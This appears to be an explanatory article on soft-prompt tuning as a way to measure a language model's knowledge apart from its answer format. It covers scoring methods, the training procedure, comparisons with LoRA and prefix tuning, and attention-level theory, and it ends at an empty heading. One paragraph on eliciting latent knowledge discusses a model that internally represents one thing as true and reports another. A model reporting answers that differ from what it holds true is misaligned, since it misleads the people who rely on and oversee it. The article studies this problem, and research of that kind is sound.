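# Soft-Prompt Elicitation: Measuring What Language Models Know Apart from How Well They Follow Instructions

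## Benchmark scores, answer formats and latent knowledge

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before a language model's input in place of written instructions. Gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure used to train most neural networks, sets the values of these vectors while the model's own weights stay fixed. Elicitation is any procedure that aims to make a model show knowledge or ability it already has. Soft-prompt elicitation uses soft prompts to try to measure how much a model knows without penalizing it for answering in the wrong format. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, proposed the technique for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare language models. They argue that benchmark scores often misrepresent what a model knows, and that the distortion is greatest for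 models that have not been trained to follow instructions.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each input token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token in all later computation. Because the model uses only vectors after this lookup, anyone with access to its internals can insert a soft prompt at that stage, made of vectors that don't correspond to any token. The ten vectors that Erkan and colleagues train are equal in size to about 0.0006% of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). That is about 42,000 numbers, or roughly 4,000 per vector.

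The model uses the embedded sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For input tokens x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, this distribution is P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

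In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and keeps adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about capital cities and arithmetic, since that helps it predict text about them. But pretraining teaches it to predict likely continuations, and an answer is only one way for a text to continue after a question. On a web page, the words after "What is the capital of Germany?" may well be the answer, while on a quiz sheet they are more likely to be "What is the capital of France?" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes early language models as a kind of autocomplete, which people put to wider use by showing several worked examples and then an incomplete phrase. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Evaluate When You Don't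 Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model can still struggle to infer its task from a short prompt alone.

Post-training changes this behavior. The developer trains the base model further, either on examples of instructions with suitable responses or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more probable. The post-trained model will usually answer a question and then stop.

### How a benchmark turns text into a score

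Answers are hard to score because a program cannot reliably tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of the field. A correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising them are language models, which are also what is being evaluated. Most benchmarks avoid the problem by limiting what counts as an answer.

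Exact match is the bluntest way to score an answer. The model gets a point only if its output matches a reference string. Erkan's blog post *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, which shares its title with the paper, gives the example of Germany's capital. The reference string is "#### Berlin", so a model that writes "It is Berlin" scores zero, the same as if it had named the wrong city. Biderman and colleagues describe a version that checks each token in turn and requires the reference token to be the one the model rates most probable at that position. A model that favors "It" over the first hash mark therefore fails before the check reaches the city's name.

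Exact-match scoring is the norm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used nothing else. About a fifth (21.1%) required a specific output format, such as JSON (a notation for structured data), which can itself be hard for a model to produce.

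A more forgiving method is answer extraction, in which a program searches the output for a pattern, such as the phrase "The answer is:" or a letter in brackets, and scores only the match. Whether this helps depends on what else the model writes. Erkan gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's; the expected output ends in "#### 16". The base model correctly calculates 24, 48 and 16, but then repeats the question, gives the answer as 8 and starts another explanation. A program looking for the hash marks finds nothing, and one that takes the number after the word "Answer" returns 8. Biderman and colleagues warn that no single pattern suits every model, and that without the extraction code and raw outputs it is difficult to tell whether a score reflects correct answers or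 compliance with the format.

Log-likelihood scoring generates no text at all. The evaluator supplies the possible answers, and the program asks how probable the model makes each one. For a question x and an answer a consisting of m tokens, the score is

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. A base model that would never have written "#### Berlin" can still get the point if it gives "Berlin" a higher probability than "Munich", "Hamburg" and "Cologne". That is why the method is common for evaluating base models, while exact match prevails after post-training.

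Scoring an answer by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities favors short answers, because every extra token lowers the sum. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.2 beats a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, because the longer answer's total probability is only 0.125. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the score by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes. Another correction subtracts log P(a), the score the answer would get without the question, to offset the model's preference for common phrases. Evaluators must also choose between two question formats. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt also lists the options with letters beside them, and the program scores the letters. The multiple-choice form partly tests instruction-following,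 because the model has to connect an answer to its label. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, got 72.4% on a set of easy science questions in the cloze form and 26.5%, close to guessing, in the multiple-choice form.

Log-likelihood scoring also has limits that no correction removes. It requires a list of candidate answers, which an open-ended task such as the seashell problem lacks, and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

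### What it means for a model to know something

All of this assumes that models have latent knowledge that can be measured apart from their output. Latent knowledge here means information in a model's weights that lets it answer correctly under some input, whether or not an ordinary prompt brings the answer out. This definition is operational, since it concerns which answers can be obtained and makes no claim about belief or understanding. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal version, which considers all the ways of asking for a piece of knowledge and sets a probability threshold somewhere above one half. The knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the model's probability for the correct answer clears the threshold for every wording. If it does so for only some wordings, the knowledge is prompt-sensitive but still counts as knowledge the model has. An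 item falls outside the model's knowledge boundary only if every wording fails.

A model's accuracy with any one prompt is therefore a lower bound on what it knows, since another wording might do better. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang (2019) gives the example of a model that cannot fill in the blank in "Obama is a _ by profession" but may be able to in "Obama worked as a _". Searching automatically for better wordings and combining the answers from several raised accuracy on a benchmark of factual relations from 31.1% to 39.6% without further training the model. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the knowledge a model shows on the prompts tested from the knowledge that some suitable wording would verify. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn evaluators that a single prompt confounds stored knowledge with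 instruction-following.

Asking the same question many times does not reveal everything a model knows either. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With two acceptable names for a city and three wrong cities, there are six pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three post-trained models, and trained a small classifier on the activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate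 even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is evidence of information that the output does not show, but it differs slightly from the evidence a soft prompt could supply, because the classifier uses the activations directly, whereas a soft prompt changes the input and the evaluator still judges the output.

The definition is only useful if "under some input" is restricted. Otherwise, any model would count as knowing an answer that the input contains, and an input that made a model always choose option C would produce correct answers to about a quarter of four-option questions. Gekhman and colleagues require that their classifier not be fitted on the fact under test. The equivalent for a soft prompt is to train the vectors on one set of questions and use them, unchanged, on another. This excludes the crude cases, but the training questions may still teach the model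 something useful for the test questions, and much of the debate about the method is about whether they do.

The essay *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, on testing models for dangerous abilities, points out that gradient descent produced the model, so the same kind of optimiser should be good at finding an input that elicits an ability the model has. A failed soft prompt is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failed hand-written prompt. It is not proof, because the soft prompt's training may have stopped before finding an input that works.

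The definition also covers both recalling facts and working out answers, which ordinary speech distinguishes. A model either has the association between Berlin and the capital of Germany or lacks it, but it has to compute the number of Leigh's seashells. An input that gets the model to write out its steps may lead to the right answer where a demand for the bare number would not. Improvement on factual questions therefore looks like recall, while improvement on arithmetic problems may mean only that the model had room to write out its steps. Many researchers nevertheless use one word for both. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), for example, treats both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" as questions about what a model knows. This usage is convenient for benchmarks that mix the two, but a higher score on GSM8K needs a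 different explanation from a higher score on a trivia quiz.

The phrase "latent knowledge" is also used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes eliciting latent knowledge as the problem of finding patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output is untrustworthy. The worry is that a model may represent one thing as true and report another. A classifier trained on correct labels may have found a representation of the right answer or only of "what the model will output", as Mallen and colleagues note of their own classifiers. Likewise, a soft prompt trained on correct labels can show that the right answer is obtainable without showing that the model's answers match what it internally represents as true.

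### Two quantities in one score

When a benchmark requires answers in a particular form, a model's score, here called task accuracy, is the share of questions for which its response contains the correct answer, multiplied by the share of those responses that are also in the expected form. Suppose base model A finds the right answer to 80% of the questions but puts only 30% of those answers in the expected form, so it scores 24%. Base model B finds the right answer to 50% and puts 90% of those answers in the expected form, so it scores 45%. Despite its lower score, A would be the better choice for a developer who plans to post-train the model, because post-training is likely to fix A's formatting and much less likely to supply B's missing answers.

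Developers often make such choices when they train several small models on different text datasets to see which dataset is best. The scoring method can decide the outcome. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian base models under two defensible evaluation set-ups and got largely opposite orders. Post-training every candidate before comparing them would remove most of this problem, but Erkan estimates that it would take weeks of computing time.

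Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can see how much of a low score is due to formatting. Soft-prompt elicitation goes further and tries to get every model to put close to 100% of its correct answers in the expected form, so that formatting affects all scores about equally. If, for example, model A can answer 80% of the questions and model B 50%, and both put 98% of their correct answers in the expected form, they score 78% and 49%, which ranks them correctly. But this works only if the tuning doesn't change how many questions each model can answer.

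## How a soft prompt is trained

Whether tuning leaves a model's knowledge unchanged depends on what the training can change and how long it runs. The training procedure comes from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* by Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), who worked with T5, a family of Google language models with up to 11 billion parameters. They wanted to use one stored copy of a model for many tasks instead of fine-tuning a copy for each, and researchers later applied the procedure to evaluation.

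### The training loop

Each training example consists of a question X and a target answer Y. The model's embedding table turns the n tokens of X into a matrix E(X) with n rows and d columns, where d is the embedding width. The soft prompt S is another matrix, with L rows and d columns. Stacking the two gives

Z = [S; E(X)],

a sequence of L + n vectors, which the model processes as it would any input of that length.

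The next step is to measure how far the model's predictions are from the target answer. For an answer with tokens y₁, …, yₖ, the cross-entropy loss is

ℒ(S) = −[log P(y₁ | Z) + log P(y₂ | Z, y₁) + … + log P(yₖ | Z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)].

This loss is the log-likelihood score with its sign reversed and the soft prompt added to the input, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the target answer. The sum covers only the answer's tokens. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trains soft prompts to predict human ratings, and its target is a score followed by an end-of-sequence token, which signals the end of generation. Including that token matters for base models, which often fail to stop after answering.

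Backpropagation then works out how the loss would change if each number in S changed slightly. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule backward through every layer until it reaches the input. Fine-tuning would use the resulting gradients to adjust the model's weights, but here the optimizer adjusts only S:

S ← S − η ∇ℒ(S),

where ∇ℒ(S) is the gradient of the loss with respect to S and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The full loop is short:

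```
freeze all the model's weights
S ← L starting vectors of width d
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    draw a batch of training pairs (X, Y)
    for each pair:
        Z ← [S; E(X)]
        run the model on Z followed by E(Y)
        compute the loss on the tokens of Y
    g ← gradient of the average loss with respect to S
    S ← S − η g
return S
```

Most optimizers refine the update, for example by rescaling the gradient. After training, the evaluator puts S in front of every test question, and the model generates an answer.

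A made-up example shows why the format tends to improve first. Suppose the target is "#### Berlin" followed by the end-of-sequence token, with the hash marks and the city counted as one token each. Before training, the model gives the hash marks a probability of 0.01, "Berlin" a probability of 0.6 after the hash marks, and the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.61 + 0.51 + 2.30 = 7.42, and about 93% of it comes from the two formatting tokens. Early training can therefore reduce the loss far more by improving the format than by improving the answer. But the objective doesn't separate format from answer, so any change to S that makes "Berlin" more probable also lowers the loss.

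### How many numbers the training can change

A soft prompt of L vectors, each of width d, contains L × d numbers. Ten vectors of width 4,096 contain 40,960 numbers, or about 0.0006% of the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure Erkan reports.

The number of adjustable values in a soft prompt depends on the model's embedding width and not directly on its size, so ten vectors can contain different numbers of values in different models. In the T5 family, the smallest model has 77 million parameters and a width of 512, so ten vectors contain 5,120 values, or 0.0067% of the model's parameter count. The largest has a width of 4,096, so ten vectors contain 40,960 values, but that is only 0.0004% of its parameter count. Two models with 7 billion parameters each can also differ in width if one has more layers than the other.

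Training a soft prompt updates very few parameters, but each step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole model, so the steps aren't proportionally faster. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes a related method that also freezes the model's weights. One pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with that method, compared with 0.3 hours for full fine-tuning. Soft-prompt evaluation is fast mostly because training stops early.

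### Settings that affect the score

The vectors need starting values. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common vocabulary words, and the embeddings of the task's possible answers, using vocabulary words for any vectors left over. The answer words worked best and the random numbers worst, but the gap disappeared in the largest model. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) instead started its 50 vectors from the embeddings of a written instruction. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes methods that start from a prompt found by automatic search.

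The evidence on how much the starting point matters is mixed. When training examples were scarce, Li and Liang got low and erratic scores from random starts. Starting from real words helped, even irrelevant ones such as "elephant", though words related to the task did slightly better. But in *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) trained mixtures of soft prompts to retrieve facts and found random starts nearly as good as informed ones. An evaluator who starts from the answer words gives the model a head start on the format. A written instruction is harder to standardize, because different models may split it into different numbers of tokens. Random vectors avoid both issues but may need more training.

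Learning rates vary widely between studies. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, and Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, say that such a large value was important for good results. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, used 0.001 for every model and says that his shared settings were not optimal for all models and tasks. The study of group fairness used 0.0001 for Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 0.00001 for Mistral models. These values aren't directly comparable because optimizers rescale gradients differently and some models have larger embeddings than others. Still, the tenfold difference between models in the fairness study suggests that a rate that suits one model may be poor for another. A low score could therefore result from a badly trained soft prompt even if the model has the answers.

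Adding vectors to a soft prompt improves performance, but only up to a point. Lester and colleagues tried lengths of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most of their models needed more than one vector to do well, and going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains. In Li and Liang's experiments, performance peaked at a length of 10 for turning tables into text and 200 for summarizing news articles. Longer prefixes reached a lower training loss but did slightly worse on the test set, a sign of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

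Position matters because most current language models process text from left to right, so a vector can affect only what comes after it. A soft prompt placed before the question can change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers, while one placed between the question and the answer can change only the answer. Li and Liang tested both positions on a set of restaurant descriptions, using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references. Vectors at the front scored 69.7, and vectors in the middle scored at most 67.9. Those vectors acted at every layer, so the gap may differ for an ordinary soft prompt.

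The vectors can go in more places in a post-trained model's input, because that input usually has a fixed chat layout. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) puts 256 vectors at the start of the system message, which holds a chat model's general instructions. *Soft Thinking* (Creo, Guéret and colleagues, 2025) puts its vectors inside the section where the model writes out its reasoning.

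Evaluation differs most from the original use in the number of training steps. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 960,000 examples in all. That is about 100 passes through BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with 9,427 training examples. Erkan's protocol uses 80 steps and about 640 examples, 1,500 times fewer. With 100 vectors, the largest T5 model took almost four hours on average to converge on BoolQ, while Erkan reports about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. Longer training gives a soft prompt more opportunity to learn the content of a task along with its format.

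An evaluator also has to decide when to stop training without looking at the test questions. Lester and colleagues chose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the soft prompt) by its score on the development set, which is made up of examples kept out of training, and then reported scores on that same set. This can make scores slightly higher than they would be on new questions. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of training steps in advance or by choosing the checkpoint on a separate part of the training data.

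Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different vectors, because the seed determines any random starting values and the order of the examples. Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for each task in SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, on the same frozen model. The average score was 90.5 and the best 91.0. On one task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 92.6 and the best 93.5. A one-point difference between two models could therefore come from the seed, so a single run of each is weak evidence for ranking them. A majority vote among the five prompts raised the overall score to 91.3, which is useful in an application but makes it harder to say what any one input can elicit.

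For problems that take several steps to solve, the evaluator must also decide whether the target answer includes those steps. Solutions in GSM8K show them, with each calculation repeated in double angle brackets. In Erkan's seashell example, the soft-prompted model writes its solution in this style and stops after "#### 16", which suggests that the training targets included the steps. If the target were only "#### 16", training would push the model to skip steps it may need. Including the steps avoids this, but then they make up most of the tokens in the loss, and training changes more than the format.

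### Prefix tuning, P-tuning v2 and LoRA

Several other methods freeze a model's original weights and train a small number of new values. They differ from soft prompts in where those values act.

Li and Liang's prefix tuning trains vectors for every layer of the model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes a new vector for every position, partly by drawing on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. With a soft prompt, training sets only the input vectors, and the model computes the vectors in later layers from them. Prefix tuning sets the vectors at the prefix positions directly in every layer, so training can choose values that the model would not have computed from any input.

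P-tuning, an earlier related method, inserts learned vectors among the embedded input tokens. Its successor, *P-Tuning v2* (2021), places them in every layer, which makes it much closer to prefix tuning than to P-tuning. *Retrieval-based Knowledge Transfer* (2023) uses P-tuning v2 to extract data from a large model for training a small one.

LoRA changes the computation itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W and add the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer uses

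W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the chosen rank is 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together, B and A contain 65,536 trainable numbers, far fewer than the 16.8 million in W but more than a ten-vector soft prompt has for the entire model.

| Method | Where the trained values act | Example for a model with 32 layers and width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Input embeddings | 40,960 numbers for 10 vectors |
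| Prefix tuning | Attention keys and values in every layer | About 2.6 million numbers for 10 positions |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices | 65,536 numbers per square matrix at rank 8 |

The prefix-tuning figure is 64 times the soft-prompt figure because each of the 32 layers needs two vectors per position, a key that determines how much attention the position receives and a value that carries the information passed on.

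Adding trained vectors at more layers often improves results. When Li and Liang restricted their method to the input embeddings, the BLEU score on the restaurant data fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors. *P-Tuning v2* also found that input-only prompts did much worse than its own method in smaller models and on question answering. Few broader comparisons exist. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), which tests seven such methods on 27 datasets, describes earlier evaluations as difficult to reproduce and limited in the models and datasets they cover.

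### The case for training only the input

The stronger method is usually the better choice for an application. Nordby argues that this doesn't hold for evaluation, because LoRA changes how a model works internally and could introduce abilities that the original lacked. He makes the same objection to prefix tuning and P-tuning v2. A soft prompt supplies a new input and leaves the model's function unchanged. If the model then gives the right answer, the original model gives that answer to at least one input, which is close to what the operational definition of latent knowledge requires.

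The argument is a good reason to prefer soft prompts. However, although Nordby considers the other methods' better performance unimportant for evaluation, a method that trains less successfully is more likely to miss an ability the model has. "Input" also has an unusually broad meaning here, since a soft prompt may elicit an answer that no written prompt would. Li and Liang rank written prompts as the least expressive, followed by trained input embeddings and then prefix tuning. Soft prompts are therefore a cleaner test than the alternatives, but training one is not equivalent to finding a better wording.

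Training a soft prompt can add new information even when the model's weights are frozen, because the vectors can store it. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) uses soft prompts for this purpose, training them on a knowledge base so that each one mainly stores information about a single entity. The frozen model can then use the prompts as an external memory. Li and Liang also mention an earlier experiment in which a frozen language model reproduced arbitrary sentences, each from a vector optimized for that sentence.

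Soft prompts can supply things other than facts. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* trained a 256-vector prompt to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. On held-out mathematics questions, the prompt moved the model's next-token probabilities most of the way toward the other version's, mainly by making it check intermediate results. Written instructions to check intermediate results did not reproduce the change. It is hard to tell from the frozen weights alone whether the prompt taught the model to check its work or elicited a habit it already had.

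Erkan responds that ten vectors and 80 steps are enough to teach the format but too little to teach new task knowledge. The small number of vectors doesn't prove this by itself, because their 40,960 numbers take up 655,360 bits at 16 bits each, while the answers to 640 four-option questions take up only 1,280 bits. The short training time is a more plausible safeguard, but it doesn't rule out the prompt learning something general that helps on the test questions.

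### What the evaluator needs

Training a soft prompt requires more access than ordinary prompting or log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator must be able to insert vectors after the embedding lookup and obtain gradients with respect to them, which in practice usually requires the model's weights. Nordby therefore expects the method to be most useful to the companies that develop models and to outside evaluators working with their permission. A provider can also run the training for an evaluator without releasing the weights. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives NVIDIA's NeMo service as an example of a commercial interface that supports soft prompts. A soft prompt works poorly on models other than the one it was trained on, so the evaluator has to train a new one for every model. The evaluator also has to train a new one for every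 benchmark whose format differs.

The evaluator also needs questions outside the test set, with target answers. Many benchmarks come with a training split, but it may be small. CB, a SuperGLUE task, has only 250 training examples, so a run of 640 would go through them more than twice. If a benchmark has no training split, the evaluator has to use some test questions for training or write new ones in the same format.

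The targets need not come from human annotators. For its 1,000 training examples, the group-fairness study used pseudo-labels, which are answers the model gave without seeing any solved examples. An evaluator could put such answers into the required format and train the soft prompt on them. Because the answers would all come from the model, it would be easier to argue that training had not supplied them, but training would also reinforce the model's mistakes.

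## What the trained vectors change inside the model

A soft prompt can affect an answer only through the frozen model's layers. Transformers pass information between positions through attention, so the soft prompt's effect starts there. A short derivation for a single layer shows what an extra vector can and cannot do.

### One extra vector in one attention layer

An attention layer multiplies each position's vector by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query of i with the keys of all positions up to i, which gives a score sᵢⱼ for each position j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

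αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Now place one trained vector p before the input. It has its own value vₚ, and its score with position i is sᵢₚ. The sum in the denominator grows to Zᵢ + exp(sᵢₚ), so p receives the share

λᵢ = exp(sᵢₚ) / (Zᵢ + exp(sᵢₚ)).

The weight of every real token shrinks from αᵢⱼ to (1 − λᵢ)αᵢⱼ, and the output becomes

oᵢ′ = (1 − λᵢ)oᵢ + λᵢvₚ.

All the real tokens shrink by the same factor, so their weights relative to one another stay the same. Suppose that at the end of "What is the capital of Germany?" the layer gives "Germany" a weight of 0.5, "capital" 0.3 and the other tokens 0.2 in total. If p takes a share of 0.2, the weights become 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. "Germany" still has five-thirds the weight of "capital", and no choice of p can change that in this layer. The vector can only dilute what the layer would have computed and add something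 of its own. (This assumes that moving the question along by one position doesn't alter the scores, which is true of the common rotary position encodings, where only the distance between tokens matters.)

With ten vectors, λᵢ is their combined share, and a weighted average of their values replaces vₚ. This average depends on the query at position i, so different tokens can receive different mixtures. The relative weights of the real tokens still don't change.

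### Why deeper layers allow more

The restriction disappears in the next layer, because the real tokens arrive there already altered. Leaving out normalization and position, the score between tokens i and j is hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their current vectors and M is a fixed matrix. Suppose the soft prompt has added the same vector δ to every token. The new score is

(hᵢ + δ)ᵀM(hⱼ + δ) = hᵢᵀMhⱼ + δᵀMhⱼ + hᵢᵀMδ + δᵀMδ.

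The last two terms do not depend on j, so they cancel when the layer normalizes the weights. The term δᵀMhⱼ remains and raises the weight of some tokens relative to others, so a suitable δ could make the second layer attend more to "Germany" and less to "capital". Each layer also contains a feed-forward network that transforms every position separately and nonlinearly, so the same δ can affect each token differently there.

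The model processes tokens from left to right, so the question cannot affect the soft prompt that precedes it. At each layer, the soft prompt's keys and values are therefore the same for every question. All differences between answers come from the frozen weights acting on the question's tokens, which attend to these fixed keys and values to varying degrees.

### What theory rules out

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved both positive and negative results about what soft prompts can do. For the positive result, they constructed a transformer that can approximate any function from a broad class (those whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes) if it receives the right soft prompt. The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of possible functions, and uses the soft prompt as an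 index into the list. The weights contain every function on the list and the prompt only selects one, so this is pure elicitation. But no one trains models to have such weights, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a soft prompt can do with a real model.

The negative result concerns a single layer. Take two inputs that end in the same token x₀, such as [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], and require a particular output at x₀ for each. The query at x₀ is the same in both cases, so x₀ receives the same average u from the soft prompt, and only the share λ can differ. Let a₁ and a₂ be the attention outputs without a soft prompt, and t₁ and t₂ the attention outputs that would lead to the required answers. The soft prompt must satisfy

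(1 − λ₁)a₁ + λ₁u = t₁ and (1 − λ₂)a₂ + λ₂u = t₂.

Wang and colleagues choose the inputs so that a₁ and a₂ are at right angles to each other and to both targets. The equation for the first input then requires u to have a component along a₁, to cancel a₁, but the equation for the second rules out any such component, so no u satisfies both. Adding vectors to the soft prompt only gives more ways to choose u, so a prompt of any length fails on these two examples.

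In tests on three small datasets built the same way, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, whereas fine-tuning the layer's feed-forward network, or applying a small LoRA update to it, brought the error almost to zero. A related theorem shows that, for a single layer, a soft prompt needs at least n vectors to memorize some datasets of n examples, provided n is smaller than the embedding width. Ten vectors can therefore fail to memorize a worst-case set of only eleven examples.

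Wang and colleagues leave open whether their two-example proof extends to several layers. For deeper models, they give a condition under which different inputs always produce different outputs, so a soft prompt cannot fit a dataset in which two inputs have the same output. The condition holds only while the soft prompt's vectors are small. When they tuned a soft prompt for Meta's LLaMA 7B, its norm (a measure of the size of its vectors) grew until the training loss leveled off, which is consistent with small vectors limiting what the prompt can fit.

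The proofs show that a soft prompt is more restricted than a change to the weights, at least in one layer. They don't predict that a soft prompt will fail on an ordinary benchmark, because they require exact output vectors, while a benchmark only requires the right token to be more probable than the others.

### How much a constant shift can do

The theory leaves open how much a fixed intervention achieves in practice. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied this for LoRA. For an input x, a LoRA update ΔW adds the vector ΔWz(x) to the output of a weight matrix, where z(x) is the vector the matrix receives. If μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, the added vector splits exactly into two parts:

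ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ).

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, and the other term varies around zero. The researchers trained LoRA updates on 26 benchmarks for 18 models from seven families. Fourteen of the models were instruction-tuned. Seventeen of the benchmarks were question-answering and classification tasks with labeled answers. The other nine tested behaviors such as answering in French, repeating the last word of the input or applying an arbitrary code.

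On the 17 tasks, keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain over the unadapted model. The figure ranged from 66% on a sentence-completion task to 99% on sorting encyclopedia articles by topic. The shared part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but the gain may not depend on it, since removing it one way still left 61% of the gain and two other ways left 84% and 75%.

They then trained the constant part directly. Their shift adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it to the hidden state at every position, whatever the input. Its mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA had 9.2 million. The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly answered correctly,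 the other typically also answered 82% correctly, compared with the 51% expected by chance.

Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 98.5% on the encyclopedia articles, but only from 50.8% to 54.3% on medical entrance-exam questions. One would expect this difference if the shift mostly supplied a task's conventions, such as the names of the categories, without adding missing facts. The difference isn't proof, since accuracy depends on both format and knowledge, and some harder tasks also improved considerably.

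Partly trained models give stronger evidence that the shift relies on what the model learned in pretraining. If a constant shift could teach a task from scratch, it should help a model that has barely begun pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tested versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining, with three training runs per task. After 9 billion tokens, in 42 of the 51 runs, neither the shift adapter nor LoRA beat always giving the most common answer by more than two percentage points. The number of such runs fell to 28 after 105 billion tokens, 3 after 449 billion and none after 3.9 trillion.

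LoRA sometimes worked earlier than a shift adapter. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, while a shift adapter could do so in 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter had caught up. This supports Nordby's view that LoRA can introduce abilities the original model lacks, and suggests that a more restricted method is less likely to do so.

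### The cipher and the lookup table

Two of the 26 benchmarks test whether a constant shift can store new content. In the cipher, the model must replace the first letter of the input according to a fixed but arbitrary substitution. In the lookup task, it must answer with the word that an arbitrary 26-entry table assigns to the input's first letter. The model cannot have learned either rule in pretraining, so any success must come from the adaptation data.

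Gröger and colleagues found that shift adapters could learn both. On larger tables, the adapters answered about 99 of 100 entries correctly and 216 of 300, but only 115 of 500. So a constant vector per layer can hold roughly 200 arbitrary associations. Some of the adapters were about as large as a ten-vector soft prompt.

Performance on unseen items distinguishes storage from elicitation in these experiments. A shift adapter trained on 8 of the 26 table entries answered 28% of test prompts for those entries and 0.1% of prompts for the other 18. When trained on 8 examples of a behavior, such as answering in French or as a pirate, it generalized, keeping 59% of its full gain on unseen instructions.

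The researchers also separated the stored table from the operation of looking up an entry. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, which cancelled out the individual entries. With this average alone, the model invented an entry 98% of the time. They then trained further vectors on the entries of a new table. The model wrote ordinary text with those vectors alone, but returned the table's entries when the researchers added the average. Its successful answers therefore depended partly on eliciting an existing ability to use a table and partly on the new contents that training supplied.

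### How far this applies to soft prompts

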